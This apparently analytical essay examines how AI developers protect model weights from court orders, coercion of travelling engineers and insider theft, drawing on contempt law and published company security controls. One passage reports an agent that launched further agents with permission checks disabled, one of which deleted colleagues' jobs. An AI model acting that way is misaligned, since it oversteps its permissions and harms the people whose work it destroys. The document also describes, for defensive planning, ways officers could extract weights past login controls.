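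In 2018, two senior specialists at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that if investigators can't get data from a company, they may hack the suspect's device instead. They said this gives a government a reason to keep quiet about security flaws it could have helped fix, which leaves everyone else exposed.

Opponents reply that if one government has a way in, anyone who discovers or steals it can use it too. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for telecommunications equipment, designed so that federal agencies could obtain its keys. The researcher Matt Blaze found a fundamental flaw in the key-recovery mechanism in 1994, and the plan had effectively ended by 1996.

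This objection is persuasive against orders for master keys or exported weights, but weaker against many of the orders an AI developer is likely to receive. A court might want records of what a suspect asked a chatbot, a regulator might want to test a model, and a government might want a dangerous model switched off. The developer can comply with all three requests on its own machines without giving anyone a copy of the weights.

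When a company can't carry out a narrow order, the order can end up affecting more people than it was aimed at. Lavabit had no ready way to isolate one customer, so it surrendered keys that exposed all of them. Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users, so it cut off everybody. A developer that can produce one user's records, or let officials test a model under supervision, can tell a judge that the officials don't need the weights.

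### Cloud providers and foreign data centres

Many developers rent some or all of their machines, so an official who wants the weights can also go to the cloud provider. The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, requires American providers to hand over customer data under a valid order even if they store it abroad. Justice Department guidance from 2017 encourages prosecutors to go first to the business that owns the data, unless that would compromise the investigation. If they go to the provider, a secrecy order may prevent it from telling the developer.

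As the provider's customer, the developer can copy Apple by encrypting stored weights with keys that the provider never holds. The provider can then surrender only encrypted files. Weights in use are harder to protect from the provider because its technicians can physically reach the machines.

A data centre abroad is also subject to the government of the country it is in. OpenAI, for example, announced a large site in Abu Dhabi with local partners in 2025. Local authorities can order the operator of such a site to cooperate, arrest its staff or seize the equipment, and a judge in California can't stop them. An operator's promise to resist would help only where the courts are independent and the police wait for their decision. Microsoft has publicly promised its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend its services there, but it could not physically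 stop a government from seizing a data centre.

A developer can reduce this exposure by deciding what each site holds. It might keep training and all checkpoints at home and send abroad only finished models whose loss it could accept. It could also keep the master key at home and release a data key to the foreign site only while the machines there pass attestation. If officials entered the foreign site, staff at headquarters could refuse to release any more keys. That would protect the files on disk, but officials who knew how could still extract the copies already loaded in the accelerators.

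## What a detained engineer could give up: a worked case

In this invented case, Nora, an engineer at an American AI company, lands at a foreign airport with her work laptop, phone and security token. The country's law resembles Hong Kong's, so officers with a warrant can demand her passwords and search anything her devices can reach. They show her a valid warrant, and she gives them every password and PIN they ask for and does not lie. After three hours they return her devices, let her go and order her to tell nobody except a lawyer about the search.

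Her account can open the checkpoints of a two-terabyte model. The officers could copy the whole model in about four and a half hours over their one-gigabit-per-second connection.

| How the company controls access | What officers can reach on the cluster | For how long | What leaks anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password only | Everything her account can open, including the whole model | Until the company changes the password, possibly months | Local files, messages, what she knows |
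| Password and security token | Everything her account can open, including the whole model | New logins for three hours; an open session for days; longer if officers add a token of their own | Local files, messages, what she knows |
| Hardware-bound key, short sessions, location checks | Nothing if the location check works; about two-thirds of the model if it fails | Three hours at most | Local files, messages, what she knows |
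| Hardware-bound key, short sessions, location checks, second-person approval, egress limit | No weights unless a colleague approves, and then less than 0.1 percent of the model | Three hours at most | Local files, messages, what she knows, including who approves requests |

If the company relies on a password, the three-hour limit hardly matters. The officers can write the password down, log in from another machine after Nora has left, and copy the model that evening. Her employer sees a login with the correct password and has no reason to change it.

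Suppose Nora also needs a token that displays a new code every 30 seconds. The officers can't start a new login after they return it. But if the company's sessions last a week and work from any machine, they can log in while they hold the token, copy the session and finish the download later. Some systems also let a logged-in user register a second token. If Nora's company uses one, the officers can add their own token and use it until somebody checks the list of registered tokens.

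If she uses a hardware-bound key and her sessions are tied to her laptop, the officers lose access when they return both devices. Until then they have the laptop, the key and the PIN, so only the location check could block them. These checks usually rely on network addresses, and the officers could route the laptop's traffic through a server in California. Three hours at one gigabit per second would give them 1.35 terabytes, or two-thirds of the model. An incomplete model won't run, but they could get the rest by keeping the devices for another hour and a half.

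Requiring a second person's approval makes the biggest difference. The officers can have Nora ask for a checkpoint, but a colleague in California has to approve the request. If the colleague carelessly approves it, an egress limit of one megabit per second would let out at most 1.35 gigabytes in three hours.

In all four cases the officers could put spyware on the laptop before returning it. Once Nora was home, they could use her sessions from inside the company's office, where the location check would pass. The secrecy order may prevent her from warning anyone. A company can avoid this problem by replacing every device that comes back from such a country, whether or not anything happened to it there.

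The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would go further by allowing access to the protected network only from specially built secure rooms, so a laptop at an airport couldn't reach the cluster.

### Files, messages and memory

None of these controls covers what is already on the devices. Nora's laptop might hold source code, experiment results and notes on why a training run failed. Her phone might show which colleagues approve exports of weights, and which of them are in debt or unhappy at work. An intelligence service could use that to choose whom to approach next.

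The 1.35 gigabytes that could pass the egress limit would hold about 450,000 pages of text at roughly 3,000 characters a page. Design documents are often stored outside the protected enclave anyway.

Nora also knows things that suspending her account can't protect, such as the model's architecture and which training methods worked. The officers in this case asked only for passwords and PINs, but a state may have other powers to question her. In national security cases in Hong Kong, police can ask a court to order a person to answer questions, according to the Legislative Council briefing.

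### When being unable to comply is a defence

Now suppose her employer had suspended her access the day before she flew. The officers demand a working login to the cluster, and she can't give them one.

American courts have dealt with this question in contempt cases, including the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Rylander* (1983). The IRS wanted the records of two companies from their president, who avoided being served with court papers for months. When a judge ordered him to produce the records, he swore that he didn't have them and then refused to answer questions about that statement.

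In Rylander, the Supreme Court accepted that a person can defend a civil contempt charge by showing that they are unable to comply now, because a court has no reason to continue if compliance is impossible. Rylander still lost because he had to produce evidence that he couldn't comply. His sworn denial didn't count because he refused to be cross-examined on it, and he couldn't use the Fifth Amendment as a substitute for evidence.

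According to a later U.S. Department of Justice brief, the trial court also convicted him of criminal contempt and sentenced him to six months in prison, which led to a further appeal. An archived page of the department's manual for prosecutors, *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, describes a good-faith inability to comply as a complete defence to criminal contempt too, but again the defendant has to demonstrate it.

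If Nora were before an American judge, she would need to raise the point early. Rylander could not argue at his contempt hearing that he had lacked the records when the judge made the original order, because he should have said so then. Courts can also infer that someone who recently had something still has it. If she logged in on Thursday, a judge will want to know why she can't on Saturday. A dated record of the suspension would help, and so would a security manager willing to testify about it.

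### Inability that someone planned

The defence is weaker for people who arranged to be unable to comply. Denyse and Michael Anderson had put their commissions from a fraudulent investment scheme into a trust in the Cook Islands. In 1998 a court ordered them to bring the money back to the United States. Under the trust's terms, an order like that was an "event of duress", which automatically removed the Andersons as trustees and left a foreign company in charge. They asked the company for the money and it refused. When they told the judge they couldn't comply, he jailed them from June to December.

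In *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding, mainly because the Andersons still controlled the trust. They had kept a separate role that let them declare that no duress had occurred. The judges also doubted that people could use an inability they had deliberately created as a defence, but left that question open. Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Rylander*, had read the older cases more generously, as protecting anyone who couldn't comply now, even if that person had wrongly failed to comply when able.

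The Andersons' trust is uncomfortably similar to a well-designed access system. Both take control away from a person who comes under pressure, and both require someone in another country to agree before anything moves. Setting up the trust almost three years before the order didn't protect the Andersons either.

Nora's position is better in several ways. Her employer suspended her account, as it does for everyone who travels, to prevent theft, and she has no hidden power to restore it. The company must also still answer to its home courts for the weights, whereas the trust was meant to put the money beyond the reach of any American court. These differences ought to matter to a judge, but no reported case seems to test them for an employee's login. A company could lose this advantage by writing in its travel policy that the aim is to defeat court orders.

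### British notices and keys she no longer has

Under Britain's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, someone who receives a notice requiring her to hand over a key need only disclose keys she has at some point between receiving the notice and the deadline. If she no longer has the key, the notice can require her to disclose any information she has that would help officials find it or read the data. Nora might therefore have to name the administrator who suspended her access.

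Under section 56 of the Act, "possession" of a key includes having an immediate right to obtain it. If Nora could phone the helpdesk and have her login restored in five minutes, prosecutors could argue that she still possessed it. The company should keep her login suspended until she is back and someone else has agreed to restore it.

The Act also has a defence for someone who could not reasonably have disclosed the key in time, provided that she discloses it as soon as she reasonably can. This would help an engineer who missed the deadline because her key was in an office safe in another country, but she would still have to produce the key eventually if she had the right to collect it.

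### Can officers make her ask a colleague?

Because exports need a second person's approval, Nora can't export the weights alone, but she can still request them. Hong Kong's rules let police demand "any other reasonable and necessary information or assistance" as well as passwords. Filing a request takes a minute and doesn't require anyone to break a technical barrier, so an officer could plausibly call it reasonable assistance. Australia's law has similar wording.

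The counterargument is that the power exists to help police search what her device can reach, and a checkpoint that needs a colleague's approval is arguably not reachable from her laptop until the colleague approves. Making her deceive the colleague with an invented work reason would also be harder to call reasonable. No court appears to have decided either point, and a traveller in an interview room is poorly placed to argue them.

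The company is safer if it assumes Nora will have to ask for the weights. Its system can reject any such request from someone who is travelling, so the colleague never has to guess whether she is under pressure. Nora can then file the request honestly and show the officers the refusal.

An American judge might be suspicious of this too. In the Andersons' case, the Ninth Circuit warned that a person can pretend to comply by sending a foreign trustee an instruction they both know he will refuse, so it expected especially strong proof that compliance was impossible. Nora's best answer would be that the rule applies to everyone and that neither she nor the colleague can waive it.

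### Preparing before the trip

A company can do most of the useful work before the engineer leaves:

- It can issue a travel laptop and phone that have never held training credentials, with only the files she needs for the trip.
- It can suspend her cluster access and keep her usual hardware key at the office.
- It can give her a short letter that says what she can't reach, that she has no power to change this, and whom officials can call to confirm it.
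- It can arrange a lawyer in the country she is visiting, who will answer the phone when her flight lands.

An empty laptop is safer than a locked one. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, says in its *Compelled Decryption Primer* (2025) that police can probably use commercial extraction tools to get into a device without the owner's help in most cases. The company should therefore assume that officers will read whatever the engineer carries.

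The letter needs to be accurate. If it says that Nora has no access to company systems but her phone still opens the company's chat, an officer who finds the chat will stop believing the rest. It should also tell her to hand over passwords for the travel devices when the law requires it, since she has no reason to risk prison for a laptop with nothing important on it.

Preparation can be illegal even before an investigation begins. An American statute makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that the person only expects. Sending every traveller with a clean laptop is ordinary security. But if Nora erased her usual laptop the night before because she had heard that police were looking for her, prosecutors could use the timing as evidence of her intent.

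### After officers have made a demand

Once officers have asked for a device or password, misleading them or destroying data can lead to criminal charges. For example, if Nora texts a colleague who then remotely wipes the laptop while police are holding it, both may have obstructed the investigation.

This can also happen by accident. Many companies have software that erases a laptop when someone reports it lost. A helpdesk worker who hears only that Nora no longer has her laptop may follow the usual procedure and destroy evidence. The company's plan for a detained employee should call for switching off remote wiping and letting a lawyer decide whether to erase the laptop.

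Suspending her account is much safer. It cuts off the account's access to the cluster but leaves everything on the laptop as the officers found it, and a company has an obvious reason to block a login it no longer controls. The company should keep the logs and any data it suspends access to. If a court has ordered the company itself to keep the account open, though, suspending it could be contempt.

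Giving a false password is a bad idea almost everywhere. In Hong Kong it can bring a longer sentence than refusing, and in Britain a wrong key doesn't satisfy the notice. Pretending to have forgotten the password is no better. If Nora doesn't want to comply, refusing openly and asking for the lawyer is less risky than pretending to help.

### Duress codes

A duress code is a second password or PIN that appears to work normally but secretly does something else, such as erase the device, open a harmless decoy account or send the company a silent alarm. Banks and alarm companies have long used such codes against robbers. Unlike a robber, a police officer with a warrant often has a legal right to a truthful answer.

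A code that erases the device carries the same risk as remote wiping. Prosecutors charged Samuel Tunick over a code that apparently wiped his phone at an American airport. A code that opens a decoy is still a false password, though a more convincing one.

The silent alarm is the easiest to defend because it destroys nothing and may only cause the company to suspend the account, but it can still breach a secrecy order. Section 54 of Britain's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* provides a defence for alerts that come entirely from software designed to show that a key is no longer secure, if the person could not reasonably have prevented the alert. Nora could hardly say that about a code she chose to type. She would have a better case if the company's system had detected an unusual login on its own.

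Duress codes also make an honest person harder to believe. If officers know that the company's laptops have them, Nora can't prove that the PIN she gave is the real one, and they may keep asking for another. A company could leave the codes off travel devices and allow their use only against kidnappers and thieves, but Nora might still have to decide whether the men questioning her are really police.

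### Could she end up worse off?

Critics can say that this approach protects the model but leaves Nora worse off. Officers may doubt that she is locked out and hold her while they check. Even if they believe her, they may realise that her employer can restore the account, and hold her to put pressure on the company.

If Hong Kong police are investigating the engineer as a suspect and a magistrate has taken her passport, she can get it back early only if withholding it would cause unreasonable hardship and returning it would not be contrary to national security, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council briefing. Having nothing left to disclose doesn't by itself meet either condition.

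Supporters reply that officials have less reason to hold someone who is known to be unable to help. This is the logic of *Rylander*, and of shop signs saying that staff can't open the safe. But such a sign works best if a robber reads it before he comes in, and a robber is in a hurry, whereas a government can wait and so may be harder to deter this way.

The evidence for either side is thin. No published study seems to compare detention times for travellers who can and can't open what officials want. Judges jailed the Andersons and Francis Rawls, who said he had forgotten his passwords, only because they thought compliance was possible. These cases show that being unable to comply is dangerous when a court doesn't believe it, but they provide little evidence about an inability that an employer can prove.

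A British case suggests legal time limits may matter more. Police can question travellers at ports and airports under Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000. The Open Rights Group's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000/Part III* notes that they have used this power to make people disclose passwords. In 2013 police held David Miranda at Heathrow for almost nine hours, then the maximum. He was carrying encrypted files from Edward Snowden's leak for his partner, the journalist Glenn Greenwald. The police kept his devices but had to let him go when the time ran out.

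The supporters' reply is convincing when officials follow the law and can check Nora's story with a phone call. It is much weaker when a government wants a hostage. A company that would restore access to free an employee gives such a government a reason to detain one, but if the company would refuse, she may stay in detention. The company has to decide which it would do and tell her before she travels, so that she can decline the trip. Where the risk of hostage-taking is serious, it would do better to hold the meeting in another country.

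## What AI developers have put in place, and what it costs them

At least one developer, Anthropic, already uses versions of most of the controls that would have protected the model in Nora's case. It is less clear whether a company can apply them to everyone who can reach the weights while competing with other developers. Isolating networks, reducing access and waiting for approvals slow researchers down, and a company that accepts these delays when its rivals don't may fall behind.

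### Anthropic's 2025 protections

In May 2025 Anthropic placed its new model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3, the third tier of safeguards in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales despite their similar names, and ASL-3 also covers misuse of the model by customers.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls that protect the weights. Six of them would matter most if officers were holding Nora's laptop:

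| Control | Effect on the officers |
|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | They need her physical key as well as her password |
| Approved devices only | They can't log in from a machine of their own |
| Approved network locations only | The system rejects sensitive requests from the airport |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | A session they take over soon expires |
| Second employee's approval for access to weights | They need a colleague to agree |
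| Egress limits | Copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice |

The other four control which programs run on staff devices, keep weights out of unapproved cloud storage, separate parts of the network and collect logs in one place.

Anthropic does not claim that these measures would stop every attacker. Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders.

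The February risk report defines "sophisticated" insiders solely by access, as those who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time. Nora would qualify because her account can open checkpoints, even if she knows nothing about hacking. If a foreign police force made her log in, she would arguably be state-compromised too. The controls might still stop the officers, but the engineers most worth coercing are outside the stated scope of ASL-3 protection.

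### Do cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' staff help run the machines its models depend on. Google also builds competing models.

Critics argued that this was hard to reconcile with ASL-3, which is supposed to stop corporate espionage. Some employees of the cloud providers might be able to access the weights. If Anthropic treats them as sophisticated insiders, its threat model leaves out perhaps hundreds of people, many of whom work for companies whose interests differ from Anthropic's.

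An Anthropic security executive replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere, including in cloud environments, and has made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships.

He addressed whether the same controls apply, but not whether a provider's own administrator belongs to the excluded group. That depends on what "access" means. A technician may have permission to maintain a machine that runs the model, but not to copy the weights or switch off the logs. Under a strict policy, the developer would promise to stop that technician from making a secret copy, whoever employs them.

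### An insider standard that reaches the chief executive

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version drops that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) is now in the second group. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. GovAI adds that the company did not lower any existing protection.

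Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter about insiders than ASL-3. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic wants developers to protect against insider threats up to and including the chief executive. A company that met this standard could not let its chief executive export the weights alone or order a subordinate to do so without further checks. This would help if a government tried to obtain a model, since it may well start by pressuring the chief executive.

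Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic should be trying hard to do at least what it says everyone should be required to do. Anthropic itself says that anything less would not keep the industry safe. The objection is strongest when Anthropic is in the lead, because that is when it has the least reason to worry about falling behind.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company can revise. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to be moving towards an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI systems to search them for worrying behaviour by people or other AIs. By July 2027, it aims to have completed a strong majority of a longer list of security improvements.

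The public roadmap omits some details to avoid revealing too much about current protections to attackers. Every full-time employee receives the full version, which helps teams coordinate but means that someone could learn those details by pressuring any of these employees, including those with no access to the weights.

### The hardening of 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many autonomous AI agents that older access controls were no longer suitable.

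Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) describes how the company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. To do this, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

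Two of these changes would directly help if an engineer were coerced. An account without standing access can't open the weights on demand, and a program she is forced to run can't send files to an arbitrary address. Anthropic has not said how many accounts lost standing access or how many still have it, so outsiders can't tell how much the first change reduced access.

One incident shows how a gap in monitoring could hide an insider. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to launch further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs.

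Anthropic discovered that an agent had deleted other people's jobs after noticing that the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to check this against. New controls would very likely prevent a repeat, although offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on sensitive clusters. An engineer under threat could do things that are much harder to notice than deleting other people's work.

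### The delay of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed AI legislation and described steps the company was already taking. The most expensive step was probably a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next frontier model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

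Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted time to meet a higher standard for both security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human values. No security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was adding more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It was also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude, to depend less on suppliers' code.

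The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei described the scale as typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry, which suggests that developers who haven't searched as hard have similar undiscovered flaws.

Anthropic has also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. These clusters may do more than the 18,000 fixes to limit what one person can give away, because a company can impose slow approvals and tight egress limits on a small group of machines without imposing them on all its researchers. It can also give fewer people accounts there.

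### OpenAI's design and its former staff's complaints

In June 2024, OpenAI described the security of its research clusters. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held research model weights. An internal service handled requests for permissions, and those permissions could expire automatically. Network controls allowed outbound traffic only to chosen destinations.

Three months later William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a US Senate subcommittee a much less reassuring account. He testified that, for long periods while he worked there, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, said he had warned the board that OpenAI's security was badly inadequate against foreign spies. OpenAI disputed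 his account and said it had not dismissed him over the warning.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Saunders had left before OpenAI published its design, and a rule requiring several people to approve access gives little protection if an engineer can exploit a flaw to get around it.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its controls after accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models. OpenAI blocked outbound connections by default, kept some technology on offline computers and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. It also restricted sensitive projects to named staff, who could discuss them only with each other.

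### Google DeepMind and other developers

By 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The policies include information security measures, but the developers planned for different attackers.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework ties RAND's security levels to what a model can do. It recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Like Anthropic, the company argues that such measures work best if the whole field adopts them. Meta's 2025 framework would limit access to a model with critical risks to a small number of experts, and protect it from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.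 xAI's framework is meant to stop motivated thieves who don't work for a state.

A company could keep the promises in these policies and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. Meta's wording also allows it to decide how much protection is enough based on cost.

### At or just below level three

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below RAND's SL3. It relied on two people familiar with the matter, who described unpublished security assessments. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

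In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has looked into how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models, says neither company fully meets SL3. Anthropic's own statements make this plausible, because RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

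Neither company offered a different rating in its published replies. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment and is a national security matter that government and industry must handle together. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws.

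The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of reaching the top level by 2028 or 2029, so they may have only two or three years to move up two levels. RAND's SL5 also requires a network with no outside connection for weights that aren't serving customers. In its May 2026 roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive, but it still planned to finish studying the idea. If those doubts are right, developers could still meet the task force's date, but they would have little time for building and testing.

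According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects its exposure to attack to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. It also expects thieves to want its model weights more as it closes easier ways to use or imitate its models without safeguards.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, puts more of the responsibility on the companies, which she says "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen emphasises the help they need from the government, such as classified threat assessments. Both can be right, because a company can remove standing access without secret intelligence but may need it to learn that a foreign service has recruited one of its contractors.

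### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company, and to follow what they publish. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but access to or theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment they run on. Under its voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, companies are to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, and companies should run background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights. Neither statute sets a RAND level or specifies how a developer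 should prepare for an order to hand weights over.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a broader duty for developers to secure their whole development environment against threats from outside and inside the company, test their defences regularly and share the details with a government agency. The agency could then check whether the controls work, but it would hold descriptions of every developer's defences and would have to guard them closely.

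### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic has published more about its controls than most companies would, but it withholds caveats about them. In its February report, it redacted a note attached to the rule requiring a second employee's approval. In the August report, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is. A redacted caveat might concern an emergency account that bypasses the second approval, or it might be trivial.

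The public list leaves out specific weaknesses, which is sensible, but it also leaves out the figures needed to judge the controls, such as the egress cap, the number of people who can request a copy of the weights, and how often approvers refuse. A developer could publish the refusal rate without helping a thief much, and could give the other figures to an independent auditor.

None of the ten controls covers what an employee should do if a court, the police or a border officer orders her to log in. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on government requests for user data, but these figures don't cover requests for weights or staff credentials. Before the trip, an engineer in Nora's position would need to ask whether her employer would send a lawyer, suspend her account and support her if she refused.

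### Can a developer afford this in a race?

Salaries are the smallest part of the cost. If Anthropic's 150 product engineers spent three months on the hardening work, they put in 37.5 years of labour. Even at an assumed $1 million per engineer per year, that would cost less than $40 million, while training the most powerful models costs billions.

Lost time hurts developers much more. Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A six-week delay would erase almost half of a three-month lead.

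A theft could set the developer back further than that. If stolen weights would erase a six-month lead over a Chinese competitor, a six-week delay is worthwhile in lead time alone when it reduces the chance of theft by at least 23 percentage points. With a twelve-month lead, 12 points would be enough. This crude comparison understates the case for the delay, because the developer also used the time for alignment work, the security improvements will protect later models too, and a thief who removed the safeguards could harm people who have no stake in the race.

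A company that worries mainly about American rivals has less reason to delay its work to improve security. If a Chinese group steals its model, every American developer loses some of its lead over China, whereas a company that delays on its own falls behind its American rivals. This is the best argument for making security a legal requirement, since a rule that slows all American developers equally doesn't change which of them is ahead.

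So far the cost has been bearable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called its model launch setbacks "costly delays". But Anthropic kept releasing models through the autumn, and investors valued it at around $1.3 trillion after it went public in November. Its shareholders may be less patient if a rival pulls ahead. A smaller developer with one product and less money might not survive a similar pause.

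The next steps would hurt research more. Rosen says that stronger protection means isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access, which could all slow model development. The draft SL5 standard would also ban interactive coding wherever programs can read the weights. A researcher tracing a fault in a training run might need to inspect the model 20 times, with each inspection depending on the last. At five minutes each, the inspections would take under two hours. If each one required a signed program and a two-hour wait, they would take 40 hours.

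Only some research needs the real weights, and developers can do much of the rest on smaller models outside the restricted clusters. Faster review would also help. If automated checks cut the wait to 15 minutes, the same search would take five hours. AI tools could reduce the delays that strong security causes in this way, provided the reviewing system is hard to fool.

The draft's ban on cables between enclaves would be harder on companies that train one model across several sites. They might have to fit the whole training run into one building, which they couldn't do quickly even with more staff, because a data centre takes years to plan and build.

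There is less evidence about morale. When OpenAI restricted information about its sensitive projects, one person told the Financial Times that staff had access to either everything or nothing, although the company later gave people more of what they needed. Researchers who dislike such rules can move to a rival with looser ones. Others may prefer to work where nobody can pressure them into handing over a model. No published study appears to measure either effect at an AI company.

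### Outside evaluators with inside access

Developers are also letting more people examine their systems closely. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, who are outside experts given employee-like access to check a company's safety practices. Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations the next month.

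These evaluators can improve security as well as check it. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Evaluators can also face the same orders, threats and bribes as engineers. An evaluator who works with several developers may learn the weak points of each, so threatening one person could expose more than one company. A small non-profit is likely to have less money for vetting, travel devices and lawyers than the companies it examines.

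Developers can keep much of the benefit of evaluation without giving evaluators a way to take the weights. To check whether approvals work, an evaluator needs to read the access logs, interview staff and watch a test request go through, but doesn't need an account that can copy a checkpoint. If an investigation requires the weights, the developer can hold the evaluator to the same rules as its own engineers, including a second approval and an expiry time on access.
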